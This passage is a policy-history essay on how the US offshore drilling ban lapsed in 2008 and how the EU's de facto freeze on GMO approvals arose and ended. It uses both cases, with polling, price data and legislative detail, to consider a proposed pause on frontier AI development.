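# Moratoria ended by economic pressure: US offshore drilling in 2008, EU approvals of genetically modified crops, and what they suggest about a frontier AI pause

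## What the two moratoria banned and how each was kept in force

A moratorium is a suspension of an activity, presented as temporary. A legislature can impose one by statute and a president by order. Officials can also create one without any legal text, by not finishing the approvals that the activity needs. Two moratoria ended while under economic pressure. In the United States, a ban on most new offshore oil and gas leasing lapsed in 2008, after fuel prices had reached a record. In the European Union, approvals of genetically modified crops and foods resumed in 2004 after a freeze of more than five years, while a complaint against the freeze was pending at the World Trade Organization. Both cases bear on a newer proposal to pause development of the most capable artificial intelligence systems, since a pause would also hold back something that companies and governments expect to gain from.

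A moratorium can end in three senses, which need not happen together. The legal ban ends when it expires or is repealed. The political agreement behind it ends when the people who used to renew or tolerate the ban stop doing so. The inactivity ends when companies drill or plant again, which may happen years later or never, because lifting a ban only permits activity. In mid-2008, for example, companies held federal offshore leases on 33.6 million acres that produced no oil or gas, compared with 10.5 million acres that did, according to *Oil Development on Federal Lands and the Outer Continental Shelf* (Humphries, 2008), a Congressional Research Service report. The usual explanations included a shortage of rigs, high capital costs and the lack of any commercial discovery.

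### The three US restrictions

The Outer Continental Shelf (OCS) is the seabed under US federal control. It usually begins three nautical miles from shore, where state waters end, and extends to about 200. A company that wants to drill there needs a lease from the Department of the Interior. The Secretary first draws up a programme of proposed lease sales, normally for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Five-Year Offshore Oil and Gas Leasing Program* (2022). The department then prepares each sale, including an environmental review, and companies bid for tracts. A lease initially runs for ten years. If the holder is not producing in commercial quantities by then and gets no extension, the tract returns to the government.

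The governing statute, the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, favours leasing. It declares that the shelf should be open to "expeditious and orderly development", with safeguards. Every closure was therefore an exception to that law, and leasing became lawful again wherever no exception remained. Three exceptions were in force in early 2008.

The oldest was an appropriations rider, a clause in the yearly law that funds the Interior Department. It forbade the department to spend money on leasing in the listed areas or on the steps leading up to leasing, so the department could not pay staff to prepare a lease sale there and therefore could not hold one. Congress first voted for such a rider in 1981, for the waters off Northern California. According to the *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling* from the Office of Congressman Gene Taylor, nearly all of California's members of Congress,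 from both parties, supported it, a Republican Senate passed it, and President Reagan signed it.

The area covered then rose and fell with each year's bargaining. *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty 2010) gives 54 million acres for 1984, 8 million for 1986 to 1988, and 84 million for 1990, the year after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. From fiscal year 1989 onward, the clause covered parts of all four offshore regions: the Atlantic, the Pacific, the Gulf of Mexico and Alaska. Some accounts say the rider lasted 26 years and others say 27, because they count differently. The 1981 vote applied to fiscal year 1982 and the last rider to fiscal year 2008, a span of 27 fiscal years if both the first and last are counted.

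The rider was vulnerable because it expired with the annual spending law that contained it, at the end of the US fiscal year on 30 September. To keep the ban, the House and the Senate had to pass the clause again every year and the president had to sign it, unless Congress could override a veto. The ban would end without any vote for drilling if Congress left the clause out of the next spending law or out of a continuing resolution, the stopgap law it passes when the regular spending bills are late. Congress had already opened the North Aleutian Basin this way, leaving it out of the spending law for fiscal 2004 at the request of Alaska's delegation. The rest of the rider also lapsed by omission, on 30 September 2008.

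Although the rider expired every year, Congress kept renewing it with little change, even while Republicans, usually the party friendlier to drilling, controlled both chambers for most of the years from 1995 to 2006. Its effects also lasted longer than twelve months, because Interior plans its sales at least five years ahead, and neither the department nor oil companies could plan reliably when Congress might change the closed areas each autumn. Hagerty reports that supporters of drilling complained of this disruption and that opponents regarded it as a benefit.

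A presidential withdrawal covered much of the same water. Section 12(a) of the Lands Act lets a president remove unleased parts of the shelf from leasing. President George H. W. Bush used it in June 1990 to close areas off California, Florida and New England for ten years, and in 1998 President Clinton extended the closure to 2012. The withdrawal needed no renewal before then, but a president could change it alone, by memorandum. President George W. Bush did so twice. In January 2007 he reopened two areas that Congress had already released, and in July 2008 he reopened the rest of the areas that the yearly rider covered.

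Where the rider and the withdrawal overlapped, leasing required both a new presidential memorandum and a spending law without the rider.

The newest restriction, the Gulf of Mexico Energy Security Act, was an ordinary statute with a long term. It closed nearly all of the eastern Gulf, and a strip of the central Gulf within 100 miles of Florida, from 20 December 2006 to 30 June 2022. In exchange, it opened a smaller tract further west to new leasing. Companies that already held leases in the closed zone could return them for credit against other payments they owed in the Gulf. Hagerty counts 85 eligible leases and puts the value of the exchange at slightly more than $60 million. The closure needed no further action to stay in force for those fifteen and a half years, but ending it early required a new act, which meant majorities in both chambers (in practice usually 60 of the 100 senators,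 to get past a filibuster) and the president's signature.

Congress had the power to end all three restrictions. It can end a moratorium imposed by either Congress or a president, and can also order lease sales in the reopened areas (Congressional Research Service, 2022). None of the three restrictions cancelled leases that companies already held, but the government sometimes paid companies to give them up. In 2002 it gave Chevron, Conoco and Murphy $115 million to relinquish leases off the Florida Panhandle.

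Humphries gives 574 million acres of the shelf as unavailable for leasing and 178 million as available. *Appropriations Riders Blocking Development of OCS and Oil Shale Resources*, a September 2008 briefing that argued for letting the ban lapse, put the closed share at nearly 86 percent, but those acre figures give about 76 percent. Government geologists estimated that the closed areas held a much smaller share of the offshore oil, about 17.8 billion barrels, or 21 percent of the undiscovered oil that existing technology could recover. Most of the rest lay in parts of the Gulf and Alaska that were already open. The estimate was the best available in 2008, but it is probably loose because the rider had also barred spending on scientific studies.

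### How the EU could stop approving without a ban

The European freeze arose from the rules for approving genetically modified organisms (GMOs), mostly crops and the food and feed made from them. It had no equivalent of the US rider.

Until October 2002 the main law was the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990). A directive binds the member states, which then write it into national law. Under this one nobody could market a GMO without written consent, and consent from one country was valid in all of them. An application went through these steps:

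1. The company applied to the national authority of the country where it meant to sell the product first, and supplied its own assessment of the risks to health and the environment.
2. The authority had 90 days to reject the application or to send it, with a favourable opinion, to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The clock stopped whenever the authority was waiting for more information from the company.
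3. The Commission passed the file to the other member states, which had 60 days to object and had to give reasons. If none objected, the first authority gave its consent and the product could go on sale across the EU.
4. If a state objected and the authorities could not settle the matter among themselves, the decision moved up to EU level. The Commission put a draft decision to a committee of member-state representatives, who voted by qualified majority, a system that weights each country's vote roughly by size and demands well over half of the total.
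5. If the committee approved the draft, the Commission adopted it. If the committee rejected it, or could not muster a qualified majority either way, the Commission had to send a proposal to the Council, where the governments' ministers sit, and they too voted by qualified majority.
6. If the Council had not acted after three months, the decision fell back to the Commission, which was to adopt its own proposal. The first country's authority then had to issue the written consent.

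Directive 2001/18, which replaced this law, tightened the risk assessment and added monitoring after sale, but kept the same sequence.

The approval rules gave a minority of governments a good deal of power. A single reasoned objection could take an application out of the quick national route. Approval then needed a qualified majority in the committee and again in the Council. States with less than half of the votes could prevent that majority by voting against or abstaining, and they did not have to show that the product was dangerous.

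On paper, this should have delayed approvals by only months. The directive made the last step mandatory: after three months of inaction in the Council, the measures "shall be adopted by the Commission". In its later written defence at the WTO, the EU, known there as the European Communities (2004), used softer wording, writing that the Commission "can" adopt the decision. The delay could become a freeze only if someone besides the minority also held back. The Commission could do so easily, because the directive set no deadline for putting a draft to the committee, and the Commission's representative chaired that committee and set the time limit for its opinion. National authorities could keep asking applicants for more data while the 90-day clock was stopped, or delay signing the final consent.

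According to the European Communities, a number of member states had also made it clear that they could not vote for any individual product until the EU changed its rules on risk assessment and long-term monitoring. The Commission proposed new rules in 1998, but the Council and the European Parliament did not adopt them until March 2001. The Commission needed support from many of the same governments to pass the new rules, which presumably made it reluctant to approve products over their objections in the meantime. Some of these governments openly declared their position in June 1999, but no institution enacted a ban. Trade lawyers therefore call this a de facto moratorium, meaning a suspension that exists in practice but not in law.

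Applicants facing this kind of delay could have sued in the European Court of Justice for failure to act. In May 2004 the European Communities told the WTO that no applicant had done so for any of the 43 products in dispute there. It is not clear from the filing why the companies held off, and the European Communities had an obvious interest in showing that they had not used the remedy available to them.

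The freeze applied only to new approvals. The 18 products that had already received consent under the 1990 directive kept it, although a safeguard clause let a government provisionally ban an approved product on its own territory. A company could also market a food made from GMOs just by notifying the Commission, if a national body found the food "substantially equivalent" to a conventional one. Thirteen products reached the market this way between 1997 and May 2004.

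The European freeze had no text and therefore no expiry date, so it continued if the European institutions did nothing, whereas the US rider lapsed unless Congress acted. Ending the freeze required the Commission to send drafts forward and, where governments deadlocked, to use the power it already had.

### A pause and pacing

A frontier AI pause halts the development of AI systems more capable than the strongest existing ones, either for a set time or until some condition is met. People can keep using existing systems during a pause. Pacing means continuing that development at less than maximum speed.

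Pacing and pausing have become rival positions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing down enough to give companies time to make each model safe and outside evaluators time to confirm it, but added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagreed and called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to allow time for a deal with China. If the talks failed, Lifland would move from a pause to pacing, with development resuming as slowly as the competition with China allowed.

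Other appeals ask only for the means to pause or slow development. In June 2026 Anthropic said that the world should have the option to "slow or temporarily pause" development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The following month more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A pause resembles the leasing ban and the approval freeze more closely than a pacing rule does, because under a pause a given training run is either allowed or not. A pacing rule limits the speed of development, and governments or companies can raise that limit gradually without ever announcing that the restraint is over.

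## How the 2008 fuel price rise ended the US offshore drilling ban

In its 2007 outlook, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistics agency of the US Department of Energy, assumed that the offshore leasing bans would stay in force until 2030, as they always had before. Congress let the rider lapse in September 2008. In the meantime, the price of US benchmark crude had roughly doubled, from an average of $67.49 a barrel in June 2007 to $133.88 in June 2008, according to EIA's *Cushing, OK WTI Spot Price FOB* (2008). The table shows monthly crude prices for 2008, pump prices from EIA's *Monthly Energy Review* (2009) and the main political steps.

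| 2008 | Crude, $ per barrel | Regular gasoline, $ per gallon | Political step |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 92.97 | 3.05 | |
| February | 95.39 | 3.03 | |
| March | 105.45 | 3.26 | |
| April | 112.58 | 3.44 | |
| May | 125.40 | 3.76 | |
| June | 133.88 | 4.07 | McCain and Bush call for an end to the ban |
| July | 133.37 | 4.09 | Bush lifts the presidential withdrawal |
| August | 116.67 | 3.79 | Obama says he could accept some drilling |
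| September | 104.11 | 3.70 | Congress passes a stopgap law without the rider |
| October | 76.61 | 3.17 | Leasing is lawful again off both coasts |

Gasoline reached a weekly record of $4.114 a gallon on 7 July and had fallen below $3 by late October (Automotive Fleet, 2008). The rider lapsed twelve weeks after the peak, while prices were falling.

### How opinion shifted

Before and during the worst of the price rise, the Pew Research Center asked Americans whether energy policy should give priority to more exploration, including mining, drilling and new power plants, or to more conservation and regulation. In a survey of 20 to 24 February, 55 percent chose conservation and 35 percent chose exploration, according to The Ocean Project's *Public sends mixed signals on energy policy according to new poll* (2008). Between 18 and 29 June, when gasoline cost a dollar more per gallon, 47 percent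 chose exploration and 45 percent chose conservation. Pew Research Center's *As Gas Prices Pinch, Support for Energy Exploration Rises* (2008) notes that conservation had led in the center's surveys since 2001.

Most of the increase came from people who had been unenthusiastic about exploration. Support rose from 26 to 51 percent among adults under 30, from 22 to 45 percent among liberals, and by 16 points, to 46 percent, among Democrats. Republicans, whose support had been far higher than Democrats' in February, were now at 43 percent.

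The shift on the general question looks more like a reaction to the price itself than to Republican leaders, though Pew did not ask about the offshore ban. McCain and Bush had both called for offshore drilling shortly before or during the June interviews, but if voters had simply been following them, Republicans should have moved the most. Republicans did move more on one specific question, with support for drilling in Alaska's Arctic National Wildlife Refuge rising by 12 points among Republicans and by 5 among Democrats.

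Between 19 and 21 May, four weeks before McCain's speech, Gallup asked Americans about drilling in closed areas. *Majority of Americans Support Drilling in Off-Limits Areas* reports that 57 percent were in favour, with support from 80 percent of Republicans, 56 percent of independents and 39 percent of Democrats. A majority therefore supported drilling there before the presidential campaign took up the subject. It is harder to tell whether the fuel price had created that majority, because Gallup had never asked the question in that form before.

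The wording of several polls also helped the drilling side. Gallup presented drilling as part of an attempt to reduce the price of gasoline. Benen points out in *With rising gas prices, reluctance to drilling fades* that Rasmussen, another polling firm, began its June question with "In order to reduce the price of gas". About two thirds of Rasmussen's respondents supported drilling off California, Florida and other states, and 64 percent thought it was at least somewhat likely to lower prices, according to the version of Benen's post on Crooks and Liars (2008).

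By late July, 69 percent of respondents to a CNN poll favoured more offshore drilling, and 51 percent believed it would lower gasoline prices in 2009 (ENN's *Poll*). EDF's *New Poll* (2008), from the Environmental Defense Fund, a group opposed to the drilling push, reports another poll from the same month. Asked which should be the government's priority, 76 percent chose new energy technology over more drilling, and 54 percent said that drilling in new areas would not lower gasoline prices.

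These results are compatible, because many people preferred renewables to drilling but still saw no reason to forbid drilling while gasoline cost $4 a gallon. But Congress was about to decide only whether to keep the ban, and a clear majority of the public wanted to lift it.

### From McCain's speech to the stopgap law

John McCain, the Republican candidate for president, told reporters on 16 June that he would call the next day for an end to the federal moratorium in states that chose to allow exploration. He said this would be "very helpful in the short term", according to the McCain Campaign's press release of that day (2008). In Houston on 17 June, he said that people paying more than four dollars a gallon could not wait for far-off plans. He also cited 21 billion barrels of proven US reserves and said that the moratorium stood in the way. That figure is the total for the country's known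 fields. Only 4.1 billion of those barrels were offshore, according to figures in Humphries, and the oil in the closed areas was mostly undiscovered.

Farley (2008), in *McCain's change in posture, not position*, a fact-check for PolitiFact, found the speech less of a reversal than the press had reported. Newspapers in 1999 had described McCain as a supporter of the moratorium, and in 2003 he had voted to call off a survey of offshore deposits, but he himself had nearly always said that the states should decide. In Houston he began to advocate drilling by the states and proposed to give them a share of the money.

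Bush took the same position within days. At first he offered to lift the presidential withdrawal once Congress had lifted the rider, and to match his action to whatever Congress had passed.

The Democrats, who controlled both chambers, answered that the oil companies should first use the leases they had. Two "use it or lose it" bills would have denied companies new leases unless they were producing from their existing tracts, diligently developing them, or giving them up. The House voted for the first by 223 to 195 on 26 June and for the second by 244 to 173 on 17 July. Both failed, by 56 and 34 votes, because Democratic leaders had brought them up under a fast procedure that allows no amendments but requires two thirds of the votes. Presumably the leaders accepted that requirement because Republicans could have forced a vote on the ban under ordinary rules.

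The bills' merits were doubtful in any case. Staff of the House Natural Resources Committee projected that idle leases onshore and offshore could yield up to 4.8 million barrels a day, nearly as much as the country then produced. Critics called that figure unattainable and warned that stricter terms would lead companies to bid for fewer leases.

On 14 July, a week after the gasoline record, Bush stopped waiting for Congress and announced a memorandum that ended the presidential withdrawal everywhere except in existing marine sanctuaries. "Now the ball is squarely in Congress's court," he said in *Remarks on Energy* (Bush 2008). Supporters of drilling no longer needed to pass a law, because most of the Atlantic and Pacific shelf would open on 1 October unless Congress passed another rider and Bush signed it.

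Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, replied the same day. *Pelosi Statement on President Bush Lifting the Executive Ban on Offshore Drilling* (2008) called the plan a "hoax" that would give millions more acres to companies already sitting on nearly 68 million. She said Bush should release some of the government's stored oil if he wanted lower prices within two weeks instead of two decades.

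Meanwhile, the drilling dispute was blocking the regular spending bills, which normally carried the rider. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee wanted to offer amendments that would open the shelf, and Democratic leaders would not allow the votes. By 8 August, Congress had passed none of the year's spending bills. Lieberman (2008), in *Congressional Moratorium on Offshore Drilling in the Outer Continental Shelf*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, saw this as an opportunity, because 1 October would be "Energy Freedom Day" if Congress let the existing restrictions expire.

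Barack Obama, the Democratic candidate, had attacked McCain's proposal in Florida on 20 June. McClatchy (2008) quotes him as saying that offshore drilling would not lower prices that year or five years later, and that by the Energy Department's own account no oil would flow until 2017. On 1 August he told a Florida newspaper that he could support limited new drilling if that was needed to get a wider deal on efficient cars and alternative energy. Polls suggested that McCain's attacks on the issue were working, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama open to offshore drilling*.

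The deal Obama had in mind was a bill from five Democratic and five Republican senators that combined some new drilling with $84 billion for other energy measures. *More compromise than change of heart* (Farley, 2008) calls his statement both a clear shift and a compromise. Neither presidential candidate was now defending the full ban.

House Democrats tried to replace the ban with a narrower one. On 16 September they passed an energy bill, H.R. 6899, that would have banned leasing within 50 miles of shore and let each state decide whether to allow it in the next 50. As the Oil & Gas Journal's *House Democrats plan moratoriums in continuing resolution* explains, the bill also gave neighbouring states a veto and the consenting state no share of the federal revenue. Critics doubted that it would open much new area to drilling, because a state would have taken on the risk of a spill for no direct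 income. The Senate never took up the bill.

Only the stopgap spending bill remained, and at first Democrats meant to put the rider in it. The Washington Times (2008) reported that more than 150 House Republicans then wrote to Bush that they would vote to uphold a veto. An override needs two thirds of the House, so 146 members can block one even when all 435 vote. If the Democrats kept the rider and Bush vetoed the bill as he had threatened, the government would run out of money on 1 October, five weeks before the election.

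On 23 September David Obey, the Democrat who chaired the House Appropriations Committee, announced that the government funding bill would not include the drilling ban rider. The White House had told him that keeping it would be an "absolute nonstarter", according to Roll Call's *House CR Will Allow Drilling Ban to Expire* (2008). The House passed the bill the next day by 370 to 58 (Scientific American, *House votes to let offshore drilling ban expire*), and the Senate passed it on 27 September by 78 to 12 (JURIST, *US Senate approves expiration of moratorium on offshore oil drilling*). The bill became law on 30 September and funded the government until 6 March 2009. A separate ban on drilling in the eastern Gulf of Mexico remained in force.

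The Senate's 78 to 12 vote was on a whole spending bill, so it doesn't show the Senate's view on drilling. The bill also funded the armed forces and veterans' care and included $22.6 billion in disaster relief, which *House OKs Stopgap Spending Bill that Ends Offshore Oil Drilling Ban* lists along with the end of a similar restriction on oil shale. A senator who wanted to keep the offshore ban could only vote to keep it by voting against everything else in the bill.

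### How much new drilling could have lowered prices

Bush and McCain offered drilling as relief from high prices. In its 2007 outlook, EIA had expected that ending the bans in 2012 would have an "insignificant" effect on oil prices, because oil sells on a world market. It projected that offshore output from the lower 48 states in 2030 would be 2.4 million barrels a day if the bans ended, compared with 2.2 million in its main projection. No new production would start before 2017. Humphries repeats the extra 200,000 barrels a day but dates them to 2020, while EIA's text dates them to 2030.

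A rough calculation shows why 200,000 barrels a day makes so little difference. The world used about 85 million barrels a day in 2008, so the addition is 0.24 percent of the total. To find a buyer for it, the price has to fall until people burn a little more oil and other producers pump a little less. How far it has to fall depends on two elasticities: the percentage by which consumption rises, and the percentage by which other producers' output falls, when the price drops by 1 percent. If the two add up to 0.3, then

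price fall = 0.24% ÷ 0.3 ≈ 0.8%.

A 0.8 percent fall in the price of crude would take about 2.5 cents off a gallon of gasoline, because crude at the June average cost $3.19 a gallon, and taxes, refining and distribution do not get cheaper when crude does. If the whole pump price fell in proportion, the saving on a $4 gallon would be about 3 cents.

The elasticities are the least certain part of the calculation. In the short run people cannot easily change their cars or commutes, and producers cannot quickly open or close fields, so the elasticities may add up to nearer 0.1. Over twenty years their total should be well above 0.3. The extra output is also uncertain. In March 2009 the EIA's acting head gave Congress a much higher figure, 565,000 barrels a day in 2030 (Gruenspecht 2009). The table combines both output figures with three values for the elasticities, again assuming crude at $3.19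 a gallon.

| Extra output, barrels a day | Elasticities add up to | Fall in crude price | Saving per gallon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1 | 2.4% | 7.5 cents |
| 200,000 | 0.3 | 0.8% | 2.5 cents |
| 200,000 | 0.6 | 0.4% | 1.3 cents |
| 565,000 | 0.1 | 6.6% | 21 cents |
| 565,000 | 0.3 | 2.2% | 7 cents |
| 565,000 | 0.6 | 1.1% | 3.5 cents |

The 21-cent case is hard to believe because it combines output that would take two decades to develop with the reactions of people who have had no time to adjust. Two other assumptions mean that all the figures are, if anything, too high. The calculation compares the new oil with world oil consumption in 2008, although consumption would be higher by 2030, and it assumes that OPEC would not cut its own production in response. If OPEC cut production by half the added amount, every saving in the table would halve.

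EIA's full model produced a similar estimate. The *Annual Energy Outlook 2009 with Projections to 2030* (2009) projected that restoring the bans would raise 2030 prices by $1.34 a barrel for imported crude and 3 cents a gallon for gasoline. For comparison, the price of gasoline fell by 23.7 cents a gallon in one week of October 2008.

Oil expected in 2030 could in principle lower prices earlier, because owners of oil would sell more of it before then. But the effect in 2008 could hardly be larger than the 2030 saving discounted to 2008. At 5 percent interest, a saving of $1.34 a barrel in 2030 is worth about 46 cents a barrel in 2008, or one cent a gallon.

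The 51 percent who told CNN's pollsters that drilling would lower prices in 2009 were therefore expecting something that no official projection supported. The White House did not quite promise it. In its *Fact Sheet* (2008) for 14 July, it referred to reducing "pressure on prices" and acknowledged under a separate heading that the proposals would take years to have their full impact, which it gave as a reason for Congress to act quickly.

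Advocates of drilling also made a longer-term case, starting with the amount of oil the ban covered. The White House put it at 18 billion barrels and Lieberman at 19.1 billion, which he equated with 30 years of imports from Saudi Arabia. Bush correctly said the oil was equal to nearly ten years of US production, but the country used about four times as much oil as it produced, so it would have covered less than two and a half years of consumption.

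Advocates also argued that the official estimates were too low because nobody had been allowed to explore. Lieberman wrote that production in the central and western Gulf had already exceeded the original expectations by several billion barrels. The Daily Signal made the same argument about the whole world, writing that proved reserves had more than doubled since 1971 even though people had kept burning oil.

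They had a point about EIA's 2007 projection, which EIA nearly tripled within two years. Gruenspecht attributed the increase mainly to higher assumed oil and gas prices, but also to a better estimate of how fast shallow Pacific fields would produce. Even with oil assumed at $50 a barrel, the projection was 440,000, more than double the old one.

But government geologists gave only a 5 percent chance that the closed areas held more than 27 billion barrels, one and a half times the central estimate. They also expected the average undiscovered field there to hold 15 million barrels of oil equivalent, compared with 59 million in the parts of the Gulf already open, and companies generally drill the big fields first. Even if output rose by half, the saving would increase from 3 cents a gallon to only 4 or 5.

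Advocates of drilling had a stronger argument about imports. EIA projected in 2009 that restoring the bans would raise the country's bill for imported fuel in 2030 by nearly $27 billion, from $376.6 billion to $403.4 billion, and the imported share of its liquid fuel from 40.9 to 43.4 percent. Someone who cared about the trade deficit, or about paying governments hostile to the United States, could reasonably want the oil even if drivers noticed no change in fuel prices.

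The third argument was safety. Lieberman wrote that modern drilling carried minimal risk of spills and that natural seepage put more oil into American waters than drilling did. Opponents worried about coastal tourism, which a rare but very large spill could damage even if average leakage was low. In April 2010 a well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, in waters the rider had never covered, and caused an enormous spill. Support for more coastal drilling had fallen to 60 percent by early May, and to 52 percent of registered voters in the next survey that Gallup (2010) describes.

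### What caused the lapse

Lobbyists on both sides attributed the end of the ban to fuel prices. Athan Manuel of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, told the magazine Grist that "the whole country went crazy" once gasoline reached $4 a gallon. Denise McCourt of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main association, said that rising gasoline prices "had a lot to do with the public sentiment". Lee Fuller of the Independent Petroleum Association of America also mentioned national security but put prices first.

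The agreement between environmental groups and the industry is some evidence for their explanation, though perhaps weaker than it seems, because both had reasons to prefer it. Critics, including the Democratic congressman George Miller, had accused environmental groups of staying out of the fight, and blaming a price shock was more comfortable than blaming a weak campaign. The industry preferred to credit the public rather than its own lobbyists.

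Better evidence comes from earlier years. Bush had signed the rider every year despite wanting more drilling. Republican Congresses had renewed it despite a long campaign against it by oil companies, partly because members from Florida and California wanted it. These conditions all existed before 2008, so they can't by themselves explain why the rider lapsed that year. The high fuel price was new, and more than 150 House Republicans were newly willing to back a veto over the rider.

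Opponents of the oil industry stressed its spending as the reason the ban ended. *End of an Era*, by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), another environmental group, blamed a lobbying campaign costing "hundreds of millions of dollars". Such claims seem to be based on a figure reported in Grist. The watchdog Public Campaign Action Fund counted $289.6 million in oil industry spending on political contributions, lobbying and paid media in the first six months of 2008. That total includes spending on other political issues, such as taxes and climate law, and without a figure for earlier years it is not evidence that 2008 was unusual.

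American Solutions for Winning the Future, a group led by the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, spent $15.6 million during the year, mostly on promoting the slogan "drill here, drill now". The campaign probably helped turn anger about prices into support for drilling rather than for fuel economy or the release of stored oil. But McCourt said that her association had increased its advertising partly because high prices had made people pay attention, so the spending was to that extent an effect of the price.

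The industry also got much less than it had asked for. According to Grist, it wanted a law that endorsed offshore drilling, gave states a share of the revenue, opened more of the Gulf and limited lawsuits against new leases. Congress passed none of that. Republican bills to open the shelf and Democratic bills to restrict drilling there both failed. The only change that took effect was the end of the ban, which did not require a majority in favor of drilling.

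Grist also reports that support for the rider in the appropriations committees had been declining for years. Congress's release of some areas from the ban in 2003 and 2006 shows some of this decline. But the effect of rising prices is hard to separate out, because regular gasoline climbed from an average of $1.59 a gallon in 2003 to $2.80 in 2007. Lieberman, who wanted the ban gone, said that renewal had been easy until recent years and that higher fuel prices had prompted the attempts to end it. All of those attempts had failed. Weaker support made the coalition easier to break, but it is unclear whether the rider would have lapsed in 2008 without that summer's prices.

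The veto threat was effective because an election was approaching. Democrats expected to gain seats and hoped to win the presidency, and a shutdown over a ban that most voters wanted to lift was an obvious risk to both. *Congress to End Offshore Drilling Ban* reports that some Democrats believed Republicans were ready to shut the government down over the issue.

The coming election also meant that the Democrats lost little by giving in. "This next election will decide what our drilling policy is going to be," Obey said, as quoted in *Continuing Resolution To Drop Drilling Moratorium; GOP Celebrates Democratic 'Capitulation'* (Johnson, 2008). The stopgap law ran only to March, and the Interior Department could not hold a lease sale in the reopened waters before 2010, so if the Democrats won, they could restore the ban before anyone had bought a tract. McCourt likewise observed that no company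 could commit money while Congress might close the areas again a few months later.

The financial crisis came last. CBS News' *Offshore Drilling Ban To Be Lifted* reports that, according to Pelosi's spokesman, Obey accepted the deal "to take a budget standoff off the table" so that Congress could deal with the crisis. Richard Charter, a veteran campaigner against offshore drilling, thought Democrats had missed an opening, because Bush needed their votes for a $700 billion bank rescue and they could have demanded the rider in return. Both accounts are plausible. The crisis made a shutdown more damaging for everyone, including Bush, which gave Democrats a reason to concede but also leverage to hold out. It probably hastened the concession, but Democrats had already given up on keeping the whole ban by the time the House passed its compromise a week earlier.

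By late September, however, prices were falling. *U.S. Gasoline Prices Down Last Week* (Moeller, 2008) reports that on 29 September crude closed at $96.38 a barrel and regular gasoline averaged $3.63 a gallon. The EIA attributes the decline to slower growth, weaker demand and then the credit crisis. If the ban had depended on the current price, Congress should have been under less pressure to end it in late September than in July.

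Bush had signed the previous rider renewing the ban in December 2007, when crude averaged $91.69 a barrel. In September 2008, when it averaged $104.11, he was threatening to veto the same clause. A rise of about $12 can hardly explain that change by itself. The politics of the summer can explain it, because between June and August the Republican candidate, the president and then the Democratic candidate had all taken public positions on drilling that they could not easily abandon when gasoline became 48 cents cheaper.

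Gasoline was also still expensive in September 2008, averaging 57 cents a gallon more than in May 2007, the most expensive month before 2008. Rasmussen Reports' *Offshore Drilling* put voter support for offshore drilling at 68 percent in both mid-November 2008 and December 2009, even though gasoline had fallen to an average of $1.69 a gallon in December 2008. Over these months at least, high prices seem to have raised support for drilling much faster than low prices reduced it.

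The price rise set off the fight and changed what politicians were prepared to defend, but the budget calendar determined when the rider lapsed. If it had expired in June, before Bush lifted the withdrawal, that would have opened very little water to drilling. Democrats would have faced the same polls if the rider had run until the following March, but the president would have been from their own party and would not have vetoed a renewal.

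## How the European Union froze and then resumed GMO approvals

The pressure to end the European freeze came from companies with pending applications, exporting countries and the EU's own law, rather than from a price shock. Few Europeans missed the GM crops of the 1990s, which helped farmers control weeds and insects but gave shoppers no benefit they would notice. Approvals restarted once the EU had passed the rules that the governments behind the freeze had demanded, although most of those governments still voted against approvals.

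### Why approvals stopped

The first GM seeds reached Europe in 1996, at the height of the scare over mad cow disease, and some accounts blame that scare for turning Europeans against GM food. In *Crisis of Democratic Governance and Centrifugal Forces in the EU*, Tiberghien and Papic (2006) find this explanation convincing mainly for Britain. In Denmark, Austria and Germany, the opposition began before the scare, and by 2006 Europeans trusted beef again but still distrusted GMOs.

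A dispute over labels damaged the approval system more directly. In December 1996 the EU cleared an insect-resistant maize made by the Swiss company Novartis, although Austria, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom opposed it. The 1990 directive did not require a label. A 1997 law on novel foods required labels, but not for products already cleared under the directive, including this maize. Austria, Luxembourg and Italy banned it. EU scientific committees found the Austrian and Luxembourg bans unjustified, but the Council would not vote to lift them.

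Other governments followed, and by January 2004 six of them had used the directive's safeguard clause nine times to restrict approved products, according to a Commission memo reprinted by Times Higher Education (*State of play on GMO authorisations under EU law*, 2004). In all nine cases the scientific committees saw no new evidence against the original approval. The Commission was slow to take the governments to court. In December 1999 its senior environment official told Reuters that legal action was unlikely in the near future (Mann, 1999).

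France changed sides during this period. Tiberghien and Papic describe it as the only government in favour of GMOs in 1997 and 1998. Environmental groups had been campaigning there since late 1996, with more success than Greenpeace's own leaders expected, and small farmers and opponents of globalisation later joined them. Emmott's *Towards a Meaningful Moratorium on GMOs* records that in July 1998 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced a two-year halt to market approvals for plants that might cross with other species, such as oilseed rape. A year later France was leading the campaign for a halt across the EU.

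Some economists and American officials suspected that the freeze was protectionist. Tiberghien and Papic doubt it, because the large farmers' organisations mostly supported GMOs or stayed neutral, and because Germany and France, which both moved to restrict the technology, had two of the biggest biotech industries in Europe. This is good evidence about who campaigned for the freeze, but weaker evidence about whether some governments, once under pressure at home, also welcomed fewer American imports.

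EU approvals of GMOs stopped months before a group of governments jointly declared, in June 1999, that they would block them. The Commission dates the last full approval to October 1998, while BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) puts the last approval of a GM crop in April 1998.

### The June 1999 declarations

In May 1999 Greece's deputy environment minister wrote to the other ministers asking for a temporary ban on new varieties until the EU had revised the 1990 directive, according to Coss (1999). The ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 June and negotiated for 20 hours. France called for a formal moratorium. Britain objected that this would be illegal, and The Independent reports that the ministers rejected the French proposal. According to a British government statement in Hansard (1999), the ministers' own lawyers had advised that they could not suspend a directive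 in force, and the Commission agreed.

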